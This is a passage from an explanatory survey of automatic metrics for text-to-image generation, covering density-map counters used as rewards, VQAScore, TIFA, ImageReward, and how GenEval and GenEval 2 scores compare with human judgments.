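T2ICount and CountGD use different starting models and outputs, so many of their errors should differ. But both learned what counts as one object from the same dot annotations in FSC-147. According to Zeng and colleagues, the annotators counted anything that partly matched the description. In one of their examples, CountGD counted balls of every colour when the text specified only one colour. If T2ICount learned the same habit, both models could count ten red balls in a picture of six red balls and four blue ones. Agreement between the two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a person.

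### Newer counters, and generated images

YOLO-Count, by Zeng and colleagues, uses a "cardinality map", which spreads a count of 1 evenly over all the pixels of each object, so each pixel of a 50,000-pixel dog contributes 1/50,000. The map still sums to the number of objects, but it involves no arbitrary dot or blob. In the shrinking test, YOLO-Count's counts were about as stable as CountGD's.

Learning such a map requires outlines as well as dots, so YOLO-Count trains first on LVIS, a dataset with outlines of 1,203 kinds of object, and then on FSC-147. Its MAE on the FSC-147 test set is 14.80, worse than T2ICount's. On images from two detection datasets, limited to kinds of object unlike any in LVIS, a version trained with more LVIS data had errors of 3.72 and 3.28, compared with 6.09 and 3.53 for CountGD. YOLO-Count processes about 50 images per second on one graphics card, compared with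 5 for CountGD, which helps when generating a picture requires many counts.

CountGD++ keeps the detector but lets the user specify what not to count. Amini-Naieni and Zisserman tested it on photographs of mixed fruit. Its MAE was 2.41 when they gave it only the name and one example of the fruit to count, and 0.41 when they added names and examples of the other fruits. CountGD++ can also make its own examples by counting once from text, then using its three most confident boxes as examples for a second count. This reduced its error on the FSC-147 test images from 16.55 to 10.29, and adding a generated picture of a single object as a further example reduced it to 8.39.

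These errors were all measured on existing images, mostly photographs, and may not carry over to generated ones. A generator, unlike a camera, can fuse two blueberries into one or draw a berry that fades into the background. Zeng and colleagues found indirect evidence of a difference when they used several counters to steer a generator towards 25, 50, 75 or 100 objects, then counted the results by hand. Steering with a density-map counter left the numbers far from the target, which they think is probably because generated images differ from the photographs in counting datasets. Their test measures the counter and the steering together, so it doesn't give an error rate for the counter alone. Measuring that would require comparing the counter's results on generated images with human counts, as Ghosh and colleagues did for GenEval with small numbers.

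### Turning the sum into a reward

Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Ψ-Sampler*, used T2ICount as a reward for generating up to 90 objects. If $c$ is the sum of the density map, $r$ the requested number and $e = c - r$ the error, the smooth L1 loss is

$$L(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| < 1 \\ |e| - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the reward is $-L(e)$. For a prompt with 60 blueberries, a sum of 55 gives a loss of 4.5, a sum of 61 gives 0.5 and a sum of 59.6 gives 0.08. For errors of one object or more, the loss is half an object smaller than the error, so an average smooth L1 loss isn't an MAE.

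The two formulas meet at an error of 1, where both give a loss of 0.5 and have the same slope. Above that, the slope is constant, so a picture that is 40 berries short gets the same push per step as one that is 2 short. With a squared error throughout, the push would be 20 times as strong for the first picture. Below an error of 1, the slope shrinks to zero as the sum approaches the target. With a plain absolute error, the push would stay at full strength until the sum passed the target, then reverse at the same strength.

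This push is a gradient, a list of how much the loss would change with a small change in each pixel. For a pixel value $x$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = L'(e)\sum_j \frac{\partial d_j}{\partial x}$$

where $L'(e)$ is the slope of the loss. Every cell contributes to the sum with the same weight, and the network that produces the cells is differentiable, so a program can compute the whole expression. If the sum is 55 instead of 60, the gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise it. The same calculation can continue back through the generator to the noise or text embedding from which it made the picture.

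A thresholded count provides no such direction because its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. With CountGD's threshold of 0.23, raising a candidate's score from 0.10 to 0.22 leaves the count unchanged, while raising it from 0.22 to 0.24 adds one object. Zeng and colleagues tried to steer with CountGD using a substitute loss that raised the estimated probability of the requested count. The generator failed to adjust the number of objects, and the pictures got worse.

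Whole-number counts can still guide generation when used to select the best of several candidates. Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026) point out in *NoiseTilt* that this takes very many draws when good candidates are rare. Using gradients avoids the need for so many draws, but gradients can push the half-finished picture away from anything in the generator's training, which lowers quality and makes reward hacking more likely.

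### A correct sum over a wrong picture

A sum can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the prompt asks for ten apples, and the picture contains nine clear ones and five half-formed ones, such as reddish curves that blend into the tablecloth. The density map gives each clear apple a mass of 1 and each half-formed one a mass of 0.2:

$$9 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.2 = 10$$

The smooth L1 loss is zero, so the picture receives the highest possible reward. A thresholded counter that scores only the nine clear apples above its threshold returns 9, and most people would probably count nine too.

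Steering could lead to such a picture. With only the nine clear apples, the sum is 9 and the loss is 0.5. Drawing a complete tenth apple removes that loss, but so does adding a faint trace of an apple in five places. Both solutions get the same reward, and the traces may need smaller changes to the picture. Once the sum reaches 10, the gradient is zero, so nothing pushes the generator to complete or remove the traces.

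A thresholded counter is an imperfect check because its count depends on the threshold. Yoon and colleagues checked their steered pictures with CountGD at a threshold of 0.3 instead of its usual 0.23. If a picture had nine clear apples and five half-formed ones that scored 0.25, CountGD would return 9 at a threshold of 0.3 and 14 at 0.23.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate a possible failure, not a measured one. Zeng and colleagues measured a related error, the over-counting of large objects, which also means that the mass on an object can differ from 1. That error doesn't establish that steering produces half-formed objects, and in tests by Yoon and colleagues, the method with the best T2ICount reward also had the lowest error by CountGD's count. The density map would help settle individual cases. Ten well-separated apples should leave ten patches with a mass of about 1 each,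 while the picture in the example would leave nine such patches and five faint ones.

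## What do VQAScore and ImageReward measure?

A density map can give the number of apples in a picture, but most prompts also specify colours, positions or a style. Some metrics therefore score the picture against the whole prompt. VQAScore and TIFA do this with a visual question-answering (VQA) model, which answers questions about an image. ImageReward instead predicts which of several pictures people would prefer.

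### VQAScore

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, turn the prompt into a single question. For the prompt "three red cups left of a lamp", the question is: Does this figure show "three red cups left of a lamp"? Please answer yes or no. A VQA model produces its answer by assigning a probability to each possible next word. VQAScore is the probability of "Yes", given the image $i$ and the question $q(t)$ made from the prompt $t$:

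$$\text{VQAScore}(i,t) = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid i, q(t))$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this probability is 0.85 for a correct picture and 0.77 for one with a fourth cup. The 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of the prompt is right or that 77% of people would accept the picture. It also doesn't show that the number of cups is the problem.

Any VQA model that exposes its probabilities can supply the score, but Lin and colleagues trained their own, CLIP-FlanT5. CLIP's image encoder converts the picture into a series of embeddings, and FlanT5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, processes them together with the question. In LLaVA-1.5, a popular open VQA model, the image comes before the question and each element can draw only on earlier ones, so the question can't affect how the model processes the image. FlanT5's encoder lets the image and question influence each other, so it can process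 the same picture differently for a question about cups than for one about lamps.

CLIP encodes the image and the prompt separately, reducing each to one embedding before CLIPScore compares them. This loses much of the prompt's structure, so CLIPScore barely distinguishes "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Gokhale and colleagues found the same problem when they reversed the directions in prompts.

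VQAScore also agrees with human raters more often than CLIPScore does. In *GenAI-Bench* (2024), which covers 1,600 prompts written with professional designers, it ordered pairs of images as the raters did 64.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for CLIPScore. VQAScore needs no human ratings for training and uses one question per image, which helps explain why many papers now report it instead of CLIPScore.

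The name VQAScore doesn't specify which model computes the score, and two VQAScores are comparable only if they come from the same model. Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, computed VQAScore with four models and compared the results with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.50 with Molmo-7B, 0.52 with Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters), 0.67 with CLIP-FlanT5 and 0.68 with the largest model, LLaVA 1.6 (34 billion). The correlation for CLIPScore was 0.29. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that CLIP-FlanT5 separates generators less clearly than OpenAI's GPT-4o does, although the trends are similar.

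### TIFA: many small questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, split the prompt into parts and check each one. A language model, GPT-3, lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each, one with a yes/no answer and one with several options. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two models disagree. A VQA model then answers the remaining questions from the picture. If $N$ questions remain, $A_i$ is the right answer to question $i$ and $\hat{A}_i$ is the VQA model's answer, the score is the share of matches:

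$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{A}_i = A_i]$$

The table lists questions that might be used for the prompt "three red cups left of a lamp". The last column gives the number of right answers for a picture with four red cups to the left of a lamp, if the VQA model makes no mistakes.

| Element | Yes/no question | Question with options | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | Are there three cups? | How many cups are there? (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0 of 2 |
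| red | Are the cups red? | What colour are the cups? (red, blue, green, white) | 2 of 2 |
| cups | Are there cups? | What is next to the lamp? (cups, plates, books, shoes) | 2 of 2 |
| left of | Are the cups to the left of the lamp? | On which side of the lamp are the cups? (left, right) | 2 of 2 |
| lamp | Is there a lamp? | What is next to the cups? (lamp, vase, clock, plant) | 2 of 2 |

The picture scores 0.8. A picture with three red cups on the wrong side of the lamp also scores 0.8, but the individual answers show which part failed, whereas VQAScore can't. The penalty for a wrong count depends on how many elements the prompt has. With ten elements instead of five, the same extra cup would lower the score by 0.1 instead of 0.2.

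Splitting the prompt can also lose the links between its parts. A picture with two red cups and one blue one contains three cups, and a VQA model might well answer "yes" when asked whether the cups are red. The picture could then score 10 out of 10, because no question asks whether there are three red cups.

The options cause a further problem with numbers. In Hu and colleagues' example for "a photo of three dogs", the options run from 1 to 4. Most of their VQA models produce a free-form answer, and the program then picks the option whose text embedding is most similar. If the prompt asks for four dogs and the picture shows six, the answer "6" matches no option, and the program may pick "4". Hu and colleagues added a "None of the above" option when people answered the same questions.

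TIFA's evaluation used 800 images, each rated by two annotators on a scale from 1 to 5. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. The best VQA model, mPLUG, gave the same answer as people to 84.5% of questions. These figures combine all types of element. Counting is a small part of the benchmark, whose prompts contain 986 counting elements and 2,265 spatial ones, compared with 7,854 objects.

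The best number of questions to ask, one about the whole prompt or several smaller ones, seems to depend on the VQA model. Chen and colleagues had each of three models write and answer its own questions, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.61 with human ratings. VQAScore did better with the largest model but clearly worse with the other two. Small questions may be easier for a weaker model than a full sentence. Soft-TIFA, a later variant of the multi-question method, averages answer probabilities instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

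### ImageReward

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is based on human rankings of pictures. It took prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that users had entered into Stable Diffusion, with four to nine pictures for each. Annotators rated every picture for alignment with the prompt, fidelity (roughly, whether it is well formed) and harmlessness, then ranked the pictures for each prompt from best to worst. The rankings for 8,878 prompts gave 136,892 pairs of pictures in which annotators preferred one to the other.

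The model is a modified version of BLIP, a network that relates images to text. It combines features of the picture and the prompt and outputs a single number, $f(T,x)$, for prompt $T$ and picture $x$. For a pair in which people preferred $x_a$ to $x_b$, the training loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(f(T,x_a) - f(T,x_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that people prefer $x_a$. If the preferred picture scores 0.6 and the other −0.4, the difference is 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred picture's score relative to the other's.

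ImageReward's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two pictures for the same prompt. Scores of 5.6 and 4.6 would give the same loss as 0.6 and −0.4, so zero has no special meaning and a negative score doesn't by itself mean a picture is bad. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt also leaves the loss unchanged, even if each prompt gets a different constant. Training therefore doesn't determine whether a 0.5 on one prompt is better than a 0.2 on another.

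ImageReward averages depend heavily on the prompts, so an average is informative only when compared with another for the same prompts. On real users' prompts, Xu and colleagues measured averages of 0.21 for DALL-E 2, 0.13 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and −1.24 for CogView 2. On COCO captions, with smaller images, DALL-E 2's average rose to 0.54 while Stable Diffusion 1.4's fell to −0.09.

On pairs of images from 466 test prompts, ImageReward gave the higher score to the image people preferred 65.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for CLIPScore. That is about as often as two annotators agreed with each other in a separate check (65.3%). People's tastes differ, so a model trained on their choices can't predict all of them.

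The labels combine judgments about several kinds of fault. Xu and colleagues ask annotators to notice wrong numbers and wrong relations, but also distorted limbs, unattractive style and harmful content. If a prompt asks for seven apples, an annotator comparing seven misshapen apples with eight beautiful ones has to decide which fault is worse, and the final ranking doesn't record the reason. Object counts are also irrelevant to many users' prompts. One example prompt in the paper asks for a mountain landscape in the style of a named photographer, with fog, sunrays and "golden hour" light. In such data, a difference of one object probably rarely decides how a pair is ranked.

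ImageReward still reflects how well a picture matches its prompt, as well as how attractive it is. *EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of how well pictures match their prompts. ImageReward's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.47, close to VQAScore's 0.49 and well above CLIPScore's 0.30. The gap between ImageReward and VQAScore was larger on human ratings from T2I-CompBench, whose prompts concentrate on object attributes and relations between objects. There, ImageReward's correlation was 0.44 and VQAScore's was 0.58.

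### Tests of numbers and positions

An overall correlation can hide a weakness in counting, so it helps to look at counting and spatial prompts separately. Lin and colleagues did this with Winoground, a test in which each item has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption describes "three white and two brown eggs" and the other swaps the numbers.

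A judge scores all four combinations of photograph and caption. It passes the text test if each photograph scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, and the image test if each caption scores higher with its own photograph. It passes the group test if it passes both. Random scores would pass the text test on 25% of items, the image test on 25% and the group test on 16.7%.

| Judge | Text | Image | Group |
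|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIPScore | 27.8% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| ImageReward | 42.8% | 15.3% | 12.8% |
| TIFA, with CLIP-FlanT5 | 26.5% | 19.3% | 16.0% |
| VQAScore, with CLIP-FlanT5 | 60.0% | 57.5% | 46.0% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

The image test is closest to judging a generator, because the prompt stays fixed while the pictures vary. ImageReward does better than chance at choosing a caption for a photograph but worse than chance at choosing a photograph for a caption. This pattern arises when one of the two photographs scores higher with both captions. Training on human preferences could explain this if it led ImageReward to score some pictures higher regardless of the caption. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because CLIPScore does even worse without such training.

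TIFA and VQAScore used the same VQA model here, so the gap between them comes from the method. Lin and colleagues attribute part of it to badly written questions, and note that forcing a yes-or-no answer discards information. On questions from a similar method, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of those whose correct answer was "no". Even when a model would answer "yes" for both the right and the wrong picture, it can still give "yes" a lower probability for the wrong one.

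Lin and colleagues also labelled each Winoground item by the skills it requires. These are the group results for counting and for spatial relations:

| Judge | Counting | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| VQAScore, with LLaVA-1.5 | 29.4% | 47.6% |
| VQAScore, with InstructBLIP | 37.3% | 41.4% |
| VQAScore, with CLIP-FlanT5 | 54.9% | 57.3% |

VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 handles both far better than CLIPScore, but it still fails on nearly half of the items. Counting isn't an unusual weakness, since VQAScore averaged 51.1% over all the advanced skills. The counting percentages are consistent with a set of only 51 items, so 54.9% would be 28 of them, and chance results on a few items could change the score noticeably.

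Winoground uses photographs. For generated pictures, Lin and colleagues had three people rate each image on a scale from 1 ("does not match at all") to 5 ("matches exactly"), and compared the average ratings with the average VQAScores:

| Generator | Counting: people | Counting: VQAScore | Spatial: people | Spatial: VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.68 | 2.9 | 0.76 |
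| Stable Diffusion XL | 2.5 | 0.71 | 3.4 | 0.82 |
| SD-XL Turbo | 2.5 | 0.72 | 3.3 | 0.80 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 2.8 | 0.74 | 3.4 | 0.80 |
| Midjourney v6 | 3.2 | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.87 |
| DALL-E 3 | 3.3 | 0.82 | 4.3 | 0.92 |

VQAScore ranks the generators in nearly the same order as people do, but its absolute values are easy to misread. Pictures that people rated 2.4, between "significant discrepancies" and "several minor discrepancies", have a VQAScore of 0.68. Anyone who read that score as the share of correct pictures would greatly overestimate how many are correct.

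The matching order is also weaker evidence about counting than it seems, because a judge that ignored numbers could have ranked the generators in much the same order on the counting prompts. A typical counting prompt, "three pink peonies and four white daisies in a garden", includes colours and a setting as well as numbers, and both the raters and the VQA model judged the whole picture. DALL-E 3 also had the highest ratings for colours, scenes and actions.

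### Seven or eight?

None of these results shows whether a judge can distinguish seven apples from eight. Both captions in a Winoground pair contain the same numbers, so the judge only has to match them to the right objects. The averages for generators don't separate a picture with one apple too many from one with no apples.

TIFA is the only one of the three methods that uses a direct question about the number. If the answer options include both 7 and 8, its result is as reliable as the VQA model's counting. With VQAScore, the model has to count without being asked to, and then lower the probability of "Yes" because of a small mismatch in an otherwise correct picture. ImageReward's training data gave the weakest signal about the difference between seven and eight apples, since annotators comparing up to nine pictures could easily have overlooked the extra apple or not cared about it.

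A tester can check whether a metric is sensitive to object counts by keeping the picture and changing the number in the prompt. For a picture of seven apples, a useful metric should score "seven apples" clearly above "six apples" and "eight apples". This test is fair for VQAScore and TIFA, but less fair for ImageReward because its training never compared scores across prompts.

The answer depends on the VQA model, and these models vary widely. Han and colleagues tested them on yes/no questions about single elements of generated pictures, using human annotations as the right answers. Without extra training, models with one to eight billion parameters answered between 63.7% and 68.2% of the questions correctly. In most categories, people had marked about half of the elements as present, so guessing would give about 50%. After training on the human annotations, the best models reached about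 77%. These figures combine all kinds of element. Counting was among the kinds that generators got wrong most often, so a bias towards "yes" would cause more wrong answers there than for most other kinds.

The largest commercial models count much better, at least in photographs. In the *Object Counting Benchmark*, updated in November 2026 and run by Roboflow, which sells image-recognition tools, models have to give a number, such as how many capsules remain in a blister pack (22). Claude Fable 5.2 was right 92.8% of the time at its high reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% at its low one, while the weakest model scored 14.4%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 74 photographs, so a lead of a few points means little.

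These results don't transfer directly to VQAScore. Its CLIP-FlanT5 model dates from 2024, and a model that counts correctly when asked for a number may still assign a high probability to "Yes" when the prompt's count is off by one. Roboflow's test is closer to asking a strong model "How many apples are there?" and comparing its answer with the prompt. Generated pictures also contain half-formed and merged objects, which photographs lack.

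### Reading a change in the scores

If a new method raises a generator's average VQAScore on the same prompts, with the same VQA model, "yes" has become more probable on average. The counts may have improved, but clearer objects, better colours or the addition of a missing lamp could also raise the score. The score may also fall when a count improves. If a generator used to draw 20 large blueberries and now draws the requested 60 small ones, the VQA model may give the picture a lower score because it is harder to interpret.

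An unchanged VQAScore is weak evidence that the counts are unchanged. Take the invented scores from above, 0.85 for three cups and 0.77 for four. If a generator draws three cups in 30% of its pictures and four in the rest, its average is

$$0.3 \times 0.85 + 0.7 \times 0.77 = 0.794$$

If it then draws three cups in 60% of its pictures, its average is

$$0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.77 = 0.818$$

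Exact count accuracy has doubled, but VQAScore has risen by only 0.024, an increase that a slight change in style could cancel. A tester using TIFA can avoid some of this dilution by reporting the counting questions separately from the average.

ImageReward can rise because the pictures have become prettier even though the number of cups is less accurate, or fall because a method that corrects the number also damages the texture. It is therefore useful for detecting lost quality when a program steers images towards a count, but of little use for showing that the steering worked. If the score doesn't change, better counts may have offset worse looks, or the score may not reflect either change. Between two pictures for the same prompt, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5% for the higher-scoring one, and a difference of 1 to 73%.

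A rise in VQAScore on prompts such as "a dog to the left of a car" is somewhat better evidence that the model follows positions if the score falls when the tester swaps "left" for "right". VQAScore and ImageReward normally can't check box layouts, because they receive the prompt but not the box coordinates. If the user draws a box for the dog in the lower left corner and the dog appears in the upper left, the image still matches the prompt, so both scores can be high even though the IoU between the dog and its box is zero.

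## Do automatic scores still agree with people?

A test like GenEval keeps the same prompts and judge for years while the generators it scores change, so its agreement with people can fall. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked GenEval for this benchmark drift by asking people to score the same pictures.

### GenEval's scores beside human scores

Kamath and colleagues made one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts with each of eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. For six of the generators, they also made images from rewritten prompts, because many newer systems first expand a short prompt into a detailed description. Three annotators judged each image, which gave 23,226 annotations. They answered separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, so that they wouldn't mark a correct but bad-looking image as wrong.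 The majority answer became the image's label, and all three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the images.

| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 85.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 82.5% | 92.8% |
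| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 87.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 82.1% | 96.7% |

GenEval slightly overrated Stable Diffusion 2.1 and underrated every other generator. The largest error, 17.7 points, was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. When prompts were rewritten, people gave each of the four best generators a score of at least 94.8%, so these generators have little room to improve on GenEval's prompts. New papers often claim gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval, which is far less than the automatic judge's error.

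The errors also change how the models rank. On the original prompts, people ranked Gemini first, but GenEval ranked it third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. With rewritten prompts, GenEval scored Gemini slightly below Stable Diffusion 3.5 large, although people scored Gemini 3.9 points higher.

Kamath and colleagues report the error only for GenEval as a whole, not for each of its six tasks, so their study doesn't show whether counting or positions drifted more.

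### What causes the gap

Kamath and colleagues blame the age of GenEval's two models, the detector and CLIP. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table, the detector labelled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, and GenEval failed the picture. Bagel also correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. The researchers suspect this is because toothbrushes in COCO usually appear in bathrooms or hands, while things in the sky are usually birds.

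These examples are convincing, but a growing gap doesn't require a judge that is getting worse. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 15% of pictures, whether they are right or wrong, and that this rate never changes. If $h$ is the share of pictures that are really right, the judge's score is

$$S = 0.85\,h + 0.15\,(1-h) = 0.15 + 0.7\,h$$

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, with $h = 0.425$, this gives 44.8%, exactly what GenEval reported. For Gemini, with $h = 0.931$, it gives 80.2%, which is 13 points too low. The judge's errors offset each other when a weak generator produces many wrong pictures, because some of those pictures wrongly pass and make up for correct ones that wrongly fail. With a strong generator, there are few wrong pictures to pass, so nearly all of the judge's errors lower the score.

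The 15% was chosen here to fit the scores, but it is close to the 17% of images on which GenEval and people disagreed in the original study, and the formula comes within 5 points of GenEval's score for all eight generators on the original prompts. Much of the gap could therefore come from an error rate that GenEval has always had, which lowers scores more as generators produce more correct pictures. Gemini and Flux.1-dev scored 4.8 and 3.3 points below the formula, perhaps because the detector handles something about their images badly. Comparing the share of correct pictures that GenEval rejects for each generator would separate the two explanations.

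Agreement also depends on which human ratings are used as the standard. In the original study by Ghosh and colleagues, people scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 57%, versus 42.5% here. The two studies used different images and asked different questions, but the 14.5-point difference is nearly as large as GenEval's biggest error.

Whatever the cause, a GenEval score of 75% or 80% for a recent generator probably understates how often it follows these prompts.

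### The GenEval 2 prompts

The replacement test, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts that a program assembles from templates. Its vocabulary has 40 objects (half of them from COCO), 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), the numbers from two to seven, six positions and three verbs. The positions are GenEval's four plus "in front of" and "behind", and the verbs are "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over".

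Kamath and colleagues measure a prompt's difficulty by its number of elements, which they call atoms. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven: two numbers, two attributes, two objects and a relation. Words like "a" and "and" don't count. They use 100 prompts for each length from three to ten atoms.

Human annotators received half of the prompts' images and checked each element separately. Only one annotator judged each image, because in a pilot sample all three annotators had agreed 91% of the time. An image counts as right at the prompt level only if every element is right.

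| Generator | Objects | Counts | Positions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev | 88.4% | 55.6% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| Bagel | 92.9% | 55.6% | 50.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 70.3% | 60.2% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 86.7% |

The best generators almost always draw the requested objects but get about three in ten counts wrong. These errors add up as prompts include more elements. Gemini got 58% of three-element prompts entirely right but only 4% of ten-element ones, and 31.0% overall. The highest overall score in the study was 35.8%, for Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts.

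### Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with Soft-TIFA, which queries a VQA model about each element of the prompt. Soft-TIFA uses templates to generate one question for every element, whereas TIFA uses a language model, which may skip parts of a long prompt. Counting questions, such as "How many bicycles are in the image?", come without answer options.

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the VQA model assigns to the right answer for element $k$. Soft-TIFA averages these probabilities over the $N$ elements in two ways:

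$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k, \qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{N} p_k\Big)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of elements that are right. The geometric mean (GM) is meant to estimate whether the whole prompt is right, since one very low probability pulls it down sharply. For a Flux.1-dev picture of the bicycles and cows, the VQA model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave "four" and "three" probabilities below one in ten million and the other five elements 0.99 each. The AM was 0.71 and the GM 0.01.

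The GM isn't the probability that everything is right, however. That would be the plain product (if the answers were independent), and taking the $N$th root makes it larger. Suppose one count is wrong and its probability is 0.05, while every other element has 0.99. In a three-element prompt the GM is 0.37, but in a ten-element prompt it is 0.73. Human scoring gives both pictures zero. This probably helps to explain why the GM runs above the human prompt-level scores:

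| Generator | Elements: people | Elements: Soft-TIFA (AM) | Whole prompts: people | Whole prompts: Soft-TIFA (GM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 70.9 | 16.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

The order of these four generators is right, but Gemini's lead over Qwen-Image on whole prompts grows from 4.2 points to 10.8. A GM of 44.6 therefore doesn't mean that 44.6% of pictures are right. At the element level, the averages are within 2 points of the human ones, but Soft-TIFA scores verbs much too low. It gave them 31.4 for these four generators, while people judged 65.0% of them correct.

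### Agreement on single pictures

To compare Soft-TIFA with other methods, Kamath and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. They computed it with four VQA models, for original and rewritten prompts together:

| Method | Qwen2-VL (August 2024) | Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) | Qwen3-VL (September 2025) | GPT-4o |
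|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 89.8% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 86.6% |
| VQAScore | 87.0% | 88.1% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Soft-TIFA (AM) | 92.2% | 91.7% | 93.0% | 88.4% |
| Soft-TIFA (GM) | 93.0% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 90.6% |

Soft-TIFA's GM did best with every Qwen model, but VQAScore was slightly ahead with GPT-4o. With Qwen3-VL, most of Soft-TIFA's lead came from the rewritten prompts, where it scored 94.4% and VQAScore scored 90.5%. On the original prompts, the difference was only 0.7 points.

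An AUROC of 50%, which random scores would give, is too low a baseline here because long prompts fail much more often than short ones. Based on human ratings of Gemini's pictures at each prompt length, a program that ignored the picture and gave shorter prompts higher scores would reach about 75%. Soft-TIFA does much better, at 94.5%, but that figure is over mixed prompts and doesn't mean that it can pick the better of two pictures for the same prompt 94.5% of the time.

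### Is Soft-TIFA less likely to drift?

Kamath and colleagues tested this by calculating AUROC separately for each generator with the three Qwen models. VQAScore agreed well with people on generators older than the VQA model but increasingly less well on newer ones, while Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less. The researchers suggest that a short question about one element is less sensitive to changes in picture style than a question about the whole prompt. The table above fits this, since VQAScore loses 5.4 points and Soft-TIFA loses 1.5 when Qwen2-VL replaces Qwen3-VL.

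This is some evidence for the claim, but all three judges belong to one family and came out within about a year of each other. Qwen3-VL, the version GenEval 2 uses, is newer than all eight generators, so the study couldn't test how well it judges later ones. Kamath and colleagues say that Soft-TIFA may drift in the same way over a longer period.

Later work shows how strongly the scores depend on the VQA model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, scored generators on 400 GenEval 2 prompts with the official Qwen3-VL-8B judge and with InternVL3.5-38B, a larger model from another family:

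| Generator | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 | 50.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 | 40.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 19.6 | 35.4 |

Changing the judge raises every score by 16 to 17 points but doesn't change the ranking of the generators. The judges also largely ranked several retrained versions of each generator the same way. Comparisons between generators may therefore hold under a different judge, but a GenEval 2 score means little without the name of the VQA model that produced it. The paper has no human labels for these pictures, so it can't show which judge is closer to human judgments. In the original study, the official judge's GM was already higher than the human scores, which makes the higher set of scores look less plausible as a share of correct prompts.

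### An audit of counting judges

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about counting in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*. They generated 6,240 images with Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. Some prompts asked for a specific number of phones, chairs or traffic lights, and others for a specific number of parts, such as the drawers of a dresser or the leaflets of a clover. An annotator decided whether each image was clear enough to count, then counted. An image passed if it was countable and the count matched the prompt.

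Five open VQA models then judged 2,280 of the images. Each model did so with and without worked examples, and with and without the option to reject a picture instead of giving a number. Over these 20 combinations, the average Cohen's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.54. In a check on 280 images, two people reached a kappa of 0.84, and when both considered a picture countable, they gave the same number 98.4% of the time.

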